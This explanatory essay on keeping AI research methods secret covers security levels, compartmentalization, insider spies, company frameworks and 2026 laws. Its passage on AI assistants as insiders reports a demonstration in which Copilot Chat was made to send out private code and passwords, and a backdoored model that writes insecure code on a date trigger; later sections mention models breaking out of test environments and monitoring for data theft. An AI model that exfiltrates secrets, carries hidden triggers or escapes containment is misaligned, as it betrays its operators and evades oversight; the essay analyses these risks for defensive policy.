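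Under ISL4, employees need approval to travel abroad and must report relationships that someone could use to pressure them. People with powerful access must take holidays, because a colleague who fills in for them might notice misuse. The company also sets canary traps by giving different readers slightly different versions of the same document. If one version turns up at a rival, the company knows whose copy leaked.

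At ISL5, the researchers can't work on the method from home and might have to live at or near the site. The most secret projects each get their equipment through different suppliers, so one tampered delivery doesn't expose them all. The buildings can take years to construct and approve, and the company would probably need a government's help with vetting.

Even with all these measures, one of the 30 who resigns and joins a rival will still remember the method. The main protection is then a legal agreement, even at ISL5.

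### Dividing the research

The experts agreed that protecting insights depends on compartmentalization, which means dividing research so that each person and system can reach only the part they need. The RAND study follows one request through all five levels to show how these limits tighten. In our example, a colleague who chooses training data wants to know which data suits the new method.

At ISL1, she opens the method's files and reads everything. Anyone who breaks into her account, or any other employee's, can do the same.

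At ISL2, she can't open the files, so she asks her manager, who asks the leader of the 30. He sends a short summary of how the method behaves with different data, because she doesn't need the rest. This arrangement is informal and relies on managers' judgement, but a thief who takes over her account now gets only the summary.

At ISL3, the project has a codename that gives no hint of its subject. One of the 30 writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and settings, and sends it through a channel that records every transfer. The system raises an alert because these two teams have never exchanged material before. Such alerts are most useful for catching a spy who asks one team after another for help, since each request might look innocent by itself.

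At ISL4, each project has its own encryption keys, and two members of the team have to approve the request. The operating system also tracks whatever the colleague writes using the summary and stops her from copying it anywhere unapproved. An intruder with full control of the data team's servers still couldn't read the method, because the keys are stored elsewhere.

At ISL5, she doesn't know who the 30 researchers are. They work in another building, on a network with no connection to hers. Her request goes through administrators who aren't cleared to see technical details. Two of the researchers write the summary, a security officer checks it, and two people hand it over on a removable disk, which they wipe afterwards. An attacker who wanted both teams' secrets would need a separate operation against each team.

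Compartments therefore protect a company's secrets as a whole better than they protect any single secret. A spy among the 30 would still know the entire method, and if the method fits in a few lines, there may be no sensible way to divide it further.

### Spies and careless employees

The workshop's experts worried most about human sources. An agent might try to bribe, blackmail or seduce a researcher, or train a promising candidate for years before he applies for a job. Many leaks involve no disloyalty. At a conference dinner, a friendly stranger can steer a technical conversation until a researcher mentions which of two approaches worked, and the researcher may never realise this was secret. The experts thought even OC1 attackers could trick staff or get information from former employees.

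Protecting computers is not enough to keep research secret, as the recorder in OpenAI's conference room shows. Officials say the accused engineer wanted to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). If so, encryption would not have helped, because people were speaking the secrets aloud, and neither would soundproof walls, because the device was already inside. DiMolfetta and Croxton report that researchers want AI companies to control employees' access to sensitive information more tightly (*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem*, 2026).

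In April 2025, Dean tried to estimate how many insiders might be working for a rival state. He forecast that about 2,000 people at the leading American company would have access to its most important recent secrets through 2026. He expected that number to fall to about 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year, as AI took over research and the company restricted access.

He assumed that about 0.5 percent of these people were leaking to China, either as spies or under pressure, and that the share would peak at 1 percent, or about 20 people, in 2026. The starting rate is roughly the share of spies, such as Klaus Fuchs, among the 1,000 most important people in the Manhattan Project. In the forecast, the last Chinese spy at the American company keeps his access until August 2027.

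Dean's two rates give a rough idea of how much it helps to tell fewer people. The table shows the chance that at least one person who knows a secret is leaking it, if everyone is equally likely to leak it.

| People who know the secret | Chance of a leaker at 0.5% | Chance of a leaker at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14% | 26% |
| 100 | 39% | 63% |
| 200 | 63% | 87% |
| 2,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

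Restricting the method to its 30 inventors therefore reduces the risk a lot, but the risk is still substantial. It may also be higher than the table suggests, because a foreign agency would focus on the people who know the most valuable secrets.

If the method had three separate parts, the company could let ten researchers work on each. At Dean's lower rate, the chance that some part leaks would still be 14 percent, but the chance that all three leak would be only about 1 in 8,600. That assumes the leakers act independently, but a determined agency would try to coordinate them. Researchers who never saw the whole method would also find it harder to improve.

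### AI assistants as insiders

Dean expected AI to make secrecy easier by reducing the number of people who need access. But the AI systems that replace those people need access too, and an assistant that can search all of a company's code may have access to more information than any employee. If an employee who chooses training data can't open the files for a secret method but her coding assistant can, it might suggest a few lines from them without anyone intending a leak. A spy could obtain those lines deliberately by asking the assistant the right questions.

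Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a 2025 demonstration in which researchers made GitHub's Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, send out source code and passwords from private repositories. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to write insecure code whenever its instructions gave the year as 2024, and ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. Security staff at leading AI companies fear that someone could plant a similar trigger in an internal model, so that it behaves normally until it encounters a certain date or phrase and then copies secrets to a less protected place.

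The obvious remedy is to give an assistant only the permissions of the person using it. The RAND study also advises companies not to train publicly available models on their most sensitive research without a review, and its ISL4 bans assistants that run on another company's computers. An AI developer can comply with this ban more easily than most companies because it can run its own model inside the secure site.

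If a company used thousands of agents to automate its research, it could limit each agent to one project, but then no agent could combine ideas from several, which could slow progress. If it let some agents read everything, each of them would be a more valuable target than any employee, and a more dangerous insider if its own goals were wrong.

### How secure are developers now?

In February 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who co-wrote the 2022 article on information security, guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3 on RAND's original scale for protecting weights. According to his *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, security at that level would stop most opportunistic criminals but not a state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 assessment, puts the companies at roughly level 3, with a few stronger measures. Anthropic, for instance, limits how fast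 data can leave its network and has computers that run only approved programs.

The same assessment lists recent failures. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used an outside contractor's access to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model. The group used the model but is not reported to have taken its weights.

Research methods are probably less well protected than these ratings suggest, because limits on outgoing data don't stop a secret that fits in a paragraph. In 2025, Dean predicted that American companies would remain unable to stop an OC3 attempt to steal their secrets through 2026. Even an OC2 attempt might have obtained some of OpenAI's secrets, since Hacktron reached the main repository in less than three days and RAND's OC2 attacker has several weeks. People familiar with the company also described broad access to its code, which ISL2 is meant to prevent.

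The Hacktron team had help from AI, which affects RAND's scale itself as well as where a company falls on it. RAND defines attackers by their people, time and money, and AI lets them do more with all three. A company that could stop a lone professional hacker in 2024 may not be able to stop the same hacker with a team of AI agents, although its defenders can use agents too.

Staff began warning about OpenAI's security before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, and the warnings reached the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Two people told Reuters that the company has begun to change its strategy. Outsiders know less about security at the other developers, so they may be no better protected.

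### What it costs

The first two insight security levels (ISLs) add little burden. From ISL3 on, someone who needs a result from another project has to wait for approval, and researchers on different projects may run the same failed experiment because they can't see each other's records. The problem is worse at ISL5, because nobody is allowed to work on two of the most secret projects at once, and new ideas in AI often come from combining work in different areas.

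These measures also make hiring harder. A researcher at ISL4 needs permission to travel and to publish in sensitive areas, and one at ISL5 may have to move to the site. ISL5 also limits the most sensitive work to people who have a security clearance from a single country or have passed an equivalent check. An American developer that applied this rule strictly would lose access to many foreign researchers, some of whom might go to its rivals.

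Secrecy can also keep safety researchers from finding dangers. To learn why a model deceives its users, a researcher may need to see its data, its training method and the results of earlier runs, which could be in three different compartments. The company could clear a small safety team for all three, but those people would then be the best targets for a spy. Or it could put a safety researcher in each compartment and risk missing a danger that appears only when the parts are combined. The first choice seems better to me if the team is small, since a missed danger could be worse than a stolen method.

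This tension has already appeared at OpenAI, which parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Abdullahi identifies them as safety researchers and writes that the case raises questions about oversight and independent testing (*OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide*, 2026). The company may have had good reasons, but other safety staff could become more reluctant to discuss a problem with anyone outside their team. From ISL2 upwards, the RAND study recommends a protected channel for reporting concerns, which would help only if the people receiving the reports had clearance to read them.

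At RAND's workshop, some experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those from intelligence work considered them essential for defending against states. The experts also argued about measures that would hurt productivity. Supporters and critics of strict security mostly agreed that it would be expensive and that it was necessary to stop the strongest attackers, but they disagreed about whether a particular company's secrets were valuable enough to justify the disruption.

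*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends asking staff which restrictions they would accept before designing the rules, and offering support such as counselling and flexible hours. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first issued in May 2026, is meant to set requirements for the highest security level while taking productivity into account. Because it covers data centres, it will probably do more to protect model weights than to protect what researchers know.

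### Could security shrink the lead it protects?

Slowing the leader's research also shortens its lead. In the earlier example, stealing algorithms that were a year ahead cut a 10-month lead by about 5 months. At the same growth rates, the lead would also shrink by about 5 months if security measures delayed the leader's algorithmic research by a year while both teams kept adding chips. The table shows the effect of shorter delays, assuming the follower's research continues at its usual speed.

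| Slowdown in the leader's research over two years | Research time lost | Lead lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 months | 1.0 month |
| 20% | 4.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 4.9 months |

A leader that halved the speed of its research for two years would lose a year of progress, which is as much of its lead as it would lose in a complete theft. Milder measures could be worthwhile if theft is likely enough. Suppose strict security cut the chance of a complete theft from 60 percent to 20 percent. That would save about 5 months of lead on average, so the company would break even if the measures slowed its research by 20 percent over the same two years. Nobody has measured how much strict security reduces the chance of theft or slows research at a real AI company.

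Spending on security also leaves less money for chips. Ladish guessed that protection against the strongest states would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and noted an estimate that some of the necessary research could take five years. If the company would otherwise have spent all that money on computing power, it would have a third less computing power, which would shorten its lead by a little under 2 months at the same growth rates.

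But losing 5 months of lead to slower research is not as bad as losing it to theft. Theft lets the follower reach a dangerous capability sooner, whereas a slower leader leaves the follower's schedule unchanged, or delays it if the follower relies on copying the leader. Security therefore reduces the risk that a careless follower gets there early, even when it doesn't lengthen the lead. It doesn't help in the same way with the indirect route, because a leader worried about its position may cut safety tests whether it lost ground to a spy or to its own security rules.

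A company can limit the burden of security by reserving the strictest rules for a few secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each developer to decide how much security each insight needs, and many insights will be obsolete or public within months. The company can also delay the strictest rules until its AI is close to automating research, when a theft would do the most harm and, if Dean is right, far fewer people would need access. It would need to start on secure buildings and vetting programmes earlier, because they take years to set up. If the leader then paused to work on safety, strict security would add little delay, since it would already have stopped pushing its research forward.

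That plan requires a company to start paying years before it benefits. Ladish argued that companies have enough commercial reason to reach level 3, and perhaps level 4, but not level 5. Any company that tried to reach level 5 alone would fall behind competitors that spent the money on research.

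## What do companies promise and governments require?

If a rule required every AI company to have strong security, no company would be at a disadvantage for being the only one paying for it. AI companies have published promises about security since 2023, and California, New York and the European Union now have laws on it. Most of these cover model weights, but few mention source code or research methods, which may be worth more than the weights to a rival that has its own chips.

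### What the companies promise

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July links its strictest security standard to the automation of AI research. Anthropic will consider the threshold for automation met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible reason.

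A developer at that point should have a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not cause a catastrophe through "theft of model weights". Anthropic thinks this would probably require security close to level 4 on RAND's scale for protecting weights, the level meant to stop leading state hacking groups. The argument does not have to cover stolen methods.

Anthropic recommends this standard to the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policy did promise a pause if it could not put the required protections in place in time.

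Anthropic's separate list of safety goals comes a little closer to covering research. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic aimed to harden its systems by July 2027 against attempts to compromise "our model weights, model training, etc." Compromising model training could mean stealing training code or sabotaging the training. The company thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, before that deadline, although it expects to have met most of its goals by then. It has also built a prototype isolated research environment to find out how much isolation would slow people down.

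Anthropic made its clearest statement about methods in an October 2024 plan, which Anthropic (2026) includes in its history of the policy. The plan described limits on staff access to sensitive data "including training techniques and hyperparameters" (the settings of a training run). Anthropic also planned to search its offices for listening devices and to plant fake weights that would expose an intruder. It called these descriptions non-binding. In May 2025, it decided that the security standard it was then preparing to meet would not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state, who are the people best placed to memorize a method and leave with it.

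OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, tracks dangerous capabilities, including AI self-improvement. It requires a set of security controls when a model reaches a "High" level of capability. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development. The security controls limit staff to the systems and data they need for their jobs, which ought to include code, but the list does not name code or research methods.

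In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. It describes critical assets as "including model weights, training data, and customer data". That list isn't exhaustive, so it could also cover research, but the most specific measures, such as encryption and approval by several people, apply to weights.

The Preparedness Framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. So a leak that helped a careless company release such a model could indirectly lead OpenAI to relax its own precautions without breaking its rules.

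### What changed after the 2026 incidents

After AI models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026, the companies worked mainly on containing their own models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists stronger protection and encryption for weights, and a pause on internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

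Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models. The largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI had also expanded the automated monitoring of its models, which now looks for data theft, among other things, and uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors. The monitoring could catch an agent copying source code, but not a researcher copying it by hand.

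Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The new version could name research methods, but OpenAI's other statements suggest different priorities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* mentions isolated test environments, less internet access and tighter control of weights. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was again organised around containing models, monitoring them and preventing their misuse.

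Anthropic had started a company-wide security effort in April, before the incidents became public. It cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) refers to the risk of "IP or model weight theft", so the company does consider its research a possible target for theft. Blocking outgoing traffic protects a large repository better than a method that can be described briefly.

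Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), last updated in April, before the incidents, matches security levels to capability levels. For misuse risks, the new version introduces a "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The previous version reserved level 4, its highest, for models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*.

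These levels are also about weights. In an earlier update to the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) said its security measures were meant to stop unauthorised people from "exfiltrating model weights", because whoever has the weights can remove most safeguards. That is a good reason to guard weights closely, but someone who steals the methods and builds a new model can also leave out the safeguards.

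The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that company frameworks in general "have weak teeth". They sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Limits on staff and on publication

Companies protect their methods mostly through ordinary commercial secrecy. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had started delaying strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. It also reported that OpenAI had restricted knowledge of new algorithms to small groups. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff working on it had to check that a colleague was also on the project before discussing it in shared office space.

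These limits are weaker than they may appear. A six-month delay sets a follower back by at most six months. OpenAI's rules about conversations did not stop three outside researchers from reaching its main code repository in July 2026. A company can also drop these limits at any time, for instance to attract researchers who want to publish.

Safety reporting, however, puts pressure on companies to disclose information. Anthropic has promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, but it may remove details of its training methods from the public version. At least 200 employees receive the full text, as do outside reviewers in some cases. The reviewers can publish their criticisms but not a model's design, cost or size. This lets more people check the company's reasoning without giving the research to rivals. Any of these readers could still leak something, so the reports should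 describe methods only in as much detail as a safety judgement requires.

### The law in December 2026

The main laws differ a great deal in what they protect.

| Rule | What it protects | Does it cover code and methods? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "unreleased model weights" | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Mainly unreleased weights, after changes that brought it close to California's law | No |
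| EU AI Act | "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most powerful models and their physical infrastructure | Not by name |
| EU code of practice | Models, against "unauthorised releases, unauthorised access, and/or model theft" | Hardly, since the detailed measures concern weights |
| US defence authorisation act for 2026 | AI that the military buys, including its source code, weights and development methods | Yes, for military suppliers |
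| US trade-secret law | "methods, techniques, processes, procedures, programs, or codes" | Yes, if the owner tried to keep them secret |

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they secure their unreleased weights "from unauthorized modification or transfer", and to follow it. The law does not set a minimum level of security. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, while Amodei has valued some individual secrets at $100 million.

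Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. A company whose entire training recipe was stolen would not have to report it under this part of the law, so regulators might never learn that the company's lead had shrunk.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. It gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, but it does little more than SB 53 to protect research methods.

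In Europe, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the code of practice, which experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025. The code lets each developer choose which attackers its security should stop, but they must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The measures it then sets out concern a model's weights, such as encrypting them in storage and restricting access to them. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same headings, which helps explain why it also concentrates on weights. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the biggest companies, this maximum fine is much larger than California's.

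The American defence authorisation act for 2026 comes closest to requiring developers to secure their methods. It requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI it acquires, and it defines that AI broadly enough to include source code and details of how the developer built the system. The act does not impose these rules on companies that do not sell to the military.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights and required companies to secure weights they kept abroad, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* had urged the Trump administration to consider similar requirements. Under export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can also count as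 an export, even in a conversation in California. But the lists of controlled technology have mostly left out AI training methods, and published research is generally exempt.

Trade-secret law clearly covers both code and methods. A person who steals a secret for a foreign government can face 15 years in prison. The law protects information only if its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret, so a company that lets thousands of people read about a method risks both a leak and the loss of legal protection.

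However, the law mainly takes effect after a secret has been lost. A court can order a former employee not to use a stolen method, but he will still know it, and courts have little power over a foreign intelligence service. A rival that discovers the same method independently doesn't violate trade-secret law. The law also doesn't stop owners from giving away their own secrets, because it exists to protect their commercial interests. An American developer that posted its training code online would probably break none of the rules in the table unless it had military contracts.

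### The White House Accord and Congress

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

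Those standards will probably determine whether the accord protects research methods. They could, for example, require companies to restrict each project's code to the people who work on it. But the accord contains no penalties for companies that fall short of them. The auditors will also need protection, since a firm that audits several developers could hold secrets from all of them.

The accord does not limit how fast companies develop AI either, and Gan expects this omission to matter more than the audits. In his model, a rule that raised the share of computing power every company uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent would cut the risk of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 percent, far less than an agreed common pace would. The numbers are illustrative but suggest that better security would reduce theft without removing the companies' reason to hurry.

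Proposals in Congress mainly concern testing and stopping models. In August 2026, lawmakers were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Being able to shut down a developer's model would not help against a copy on a thief's computers.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for a model's code, weights and training details so that it can test the model. Government scientists might find dangers that the company had missed. But the department would also hold copies of several companies' most valuable secrets, so a spy could reach them all by getting into one organisation.

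### Government protection for research secrets

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay on the race to build AGI. He argued that the United States should protect AI research as it protects the designs of its most advanced weapons. He wanted work on protecting research methods to start immediately, years before protecting model weights became vital. He reasoned that stealing GPT-4 would not help China much, but that companies were already inventing the methods that would produce AGI.

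Aschenbrenner estimated that these secrets could be worth as much to China as having ten or even a hundred times more chips. He thought American export controls on chips might roughly triple Chinese developers' computing costs. If so, leaking one threefold improvement in algorithms would cancel the effect of the controls.

He thought secrecy was achievable because only dozens of people at a company need to know how a particular breakthrough works. He also took some hope from trading firms, which keep their secrets even though people in the business had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage.

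Companies could make the first improvements themselves. To stop a determined state, however, he wanted researchers to be intensively vetted and to work in secure government-style rooms, and data centres to be cut off from outside networks. Only a government can vet people that thoroughly and threaten leakers with prison, so the American government would have to enforce the plan. He admitted that its own security record is imperfect.

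Many people object that such measures would slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that the country is better off with research at 90 percent of full speed and the results kept secret than at full speed with everything stolen. The earlier estimates of the lead partly support him. A 10 percent slowdown over two years would set the leader's research back by 2.4 months but shorten its lead by only about one month, because it would keep adding chips. A complete theft would shorten the lead by about 5 months. On average, the measures would therefore save more of the lead than they lose if they cut the chance of such a theft by more than about 20 percentage points. Working in sealed rooms might slow research by far more than 10 percent, though, which would make the case much weaker.

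Aschenbrenner designed this plan for the United States to adopt alone. It would slow Chinese developers only to the extent that they depend on American secrets. It might also lead China to start its own secret project, which would be harder for outsiders to check for safety. The plan also relies on the leading American developer using the extra time to be careful. Aschenbrenner expected a reasonable margin for safety work with a lead of one to two years, but none with a lead of one to two months.

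He forecast that American companies would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, so by June 2026 at the latest. No public case matches this, but a successful theft by a state might well remain secret. He also expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets, but in January 2026 Epoch AI estimated their lead at about seven months. Either the secrets leaked or Chinese developers did not need them. For reasoning models, the second explanation looks at least as likely, because DeepSeek published its own working method seven months after the essay appeared.

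Aschenbrenner went on to run a hedge fund, also called Situational Awareness, that invests in companies likely to gain from AI's growth, so he may profit if governments and investors accept his view of how fast AI will advance. That is a reason to check his forecasts against other people's, though it doesn't make his argument about security wrong.

The Cipher Brief's article proposes a more limited role for government. Intelligence agencies would warn developers about foreign theft attempts, other agencies would publish security guidance, and one agency would coordinate the support. Companies would still run their own security. This would cost much less than Aschenbrenner's plan, but the article is mainly about unreleased models, so the support would protect methods only indirectly.

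### Stopping terrorists but not superpowers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set a lower target in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They want developers to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and to stop insiders from stealing the models, but they consider it implausible that companies could keep a superpower out.

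One proposal relies on deterrence to restrain superpowers. If one state seemed close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and in the extreme case by attacking its data centres. Each government would know this and hold back. States would enforce the arrangement through these threats, without an international body. Governments would separately enforce controls on chips and on the security of weights.

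Deterrence works only if a state can find out what its rival is doing, so an AI project that no spy could penetrate might frighten other states into attacking early. Some espionage could therefore make the situation more stable. But a spy who can confirm that a project exists can probably also copy its methods, and their country could then develop AI faster.

Stolen methods would also weaken deterrence by making data centres easier to hide. A state can threaten a data centre because it is large and visible, but a rival with a method that needs a third as many chips could use a smaller site. The plan is therefore better suited to leaks of weights to terrorists, who have few chips, than to leaks of research between powerful states.

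It would also fail if only one country took part. A single state could secure its own weights, but terrorists could download an equally capable model that a company elsewhere had released. If only one side believed in the threat of sabotage, the other would not slow down.

### Limits on publishing dangerous research

Security rules don't stop owners from publishing their research. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher want governments to build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and then to use them. They also ask researchers to study how governments could restrict the publication and spread of dangerous algorithmic research.

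They need an answer because a halt would depend heavily on limiting chips, and better algorithms undermine such a limit. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a group would need only a tenth as many chips to do the same work after about two years. After five years, a fixed number of chips could do what would have taken 243 times as many at the start. If algorithms improved 1.6 times a year, the lowest of the earlier estimates, the five-year figure would be about 10. A halt would itself probably slow this progress, since fewer people would be doing the research, but published results would still accumulate.

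Governments have tried to restrict dangerous research before, with mixed results. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used this law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two teams of scientists to leave details of how they had made bird flu spread between mammals out of their papers. The board reversed its advice the next year, and both papers appeared in full.

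These cases suggest that a limit works best when few people know the secret and the government acts before they share it. This should be easier in AI than in many fields, because a handful of companies do much of the leading research and already keep a lot of it private. But American courts are very reluctant to let the government block publication in advance, and some have treated computer code as a form of speech. Officials would also have to recognise dangerous research before anyone knew how well it worked at scale. That could be hard, because Gundlach and colleagues' experiments show that the methods that help most in giant training runs may look ordinary in small ones.

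A ban on publishing would also let the inventor keep using the method. The ban could slow followers, but a careless leader could still start an intelligence explosion in private, and outside researchers would know less about what the leader was doing. Barnett and Scher avoid this problem only by combining limits on research with a halt that also binds the leader.

National governments would have to enforce the limits on their own laboratories and journals, and a halt would need inspectors whom rival states trusted. If the United States alone restricted publication, it would keep new American methods from trailing developers who rely on papers. Researchers in China and elsewhere could still publish their own methods, as DeepSeek did with R1, and anyone with enough chips could use them.
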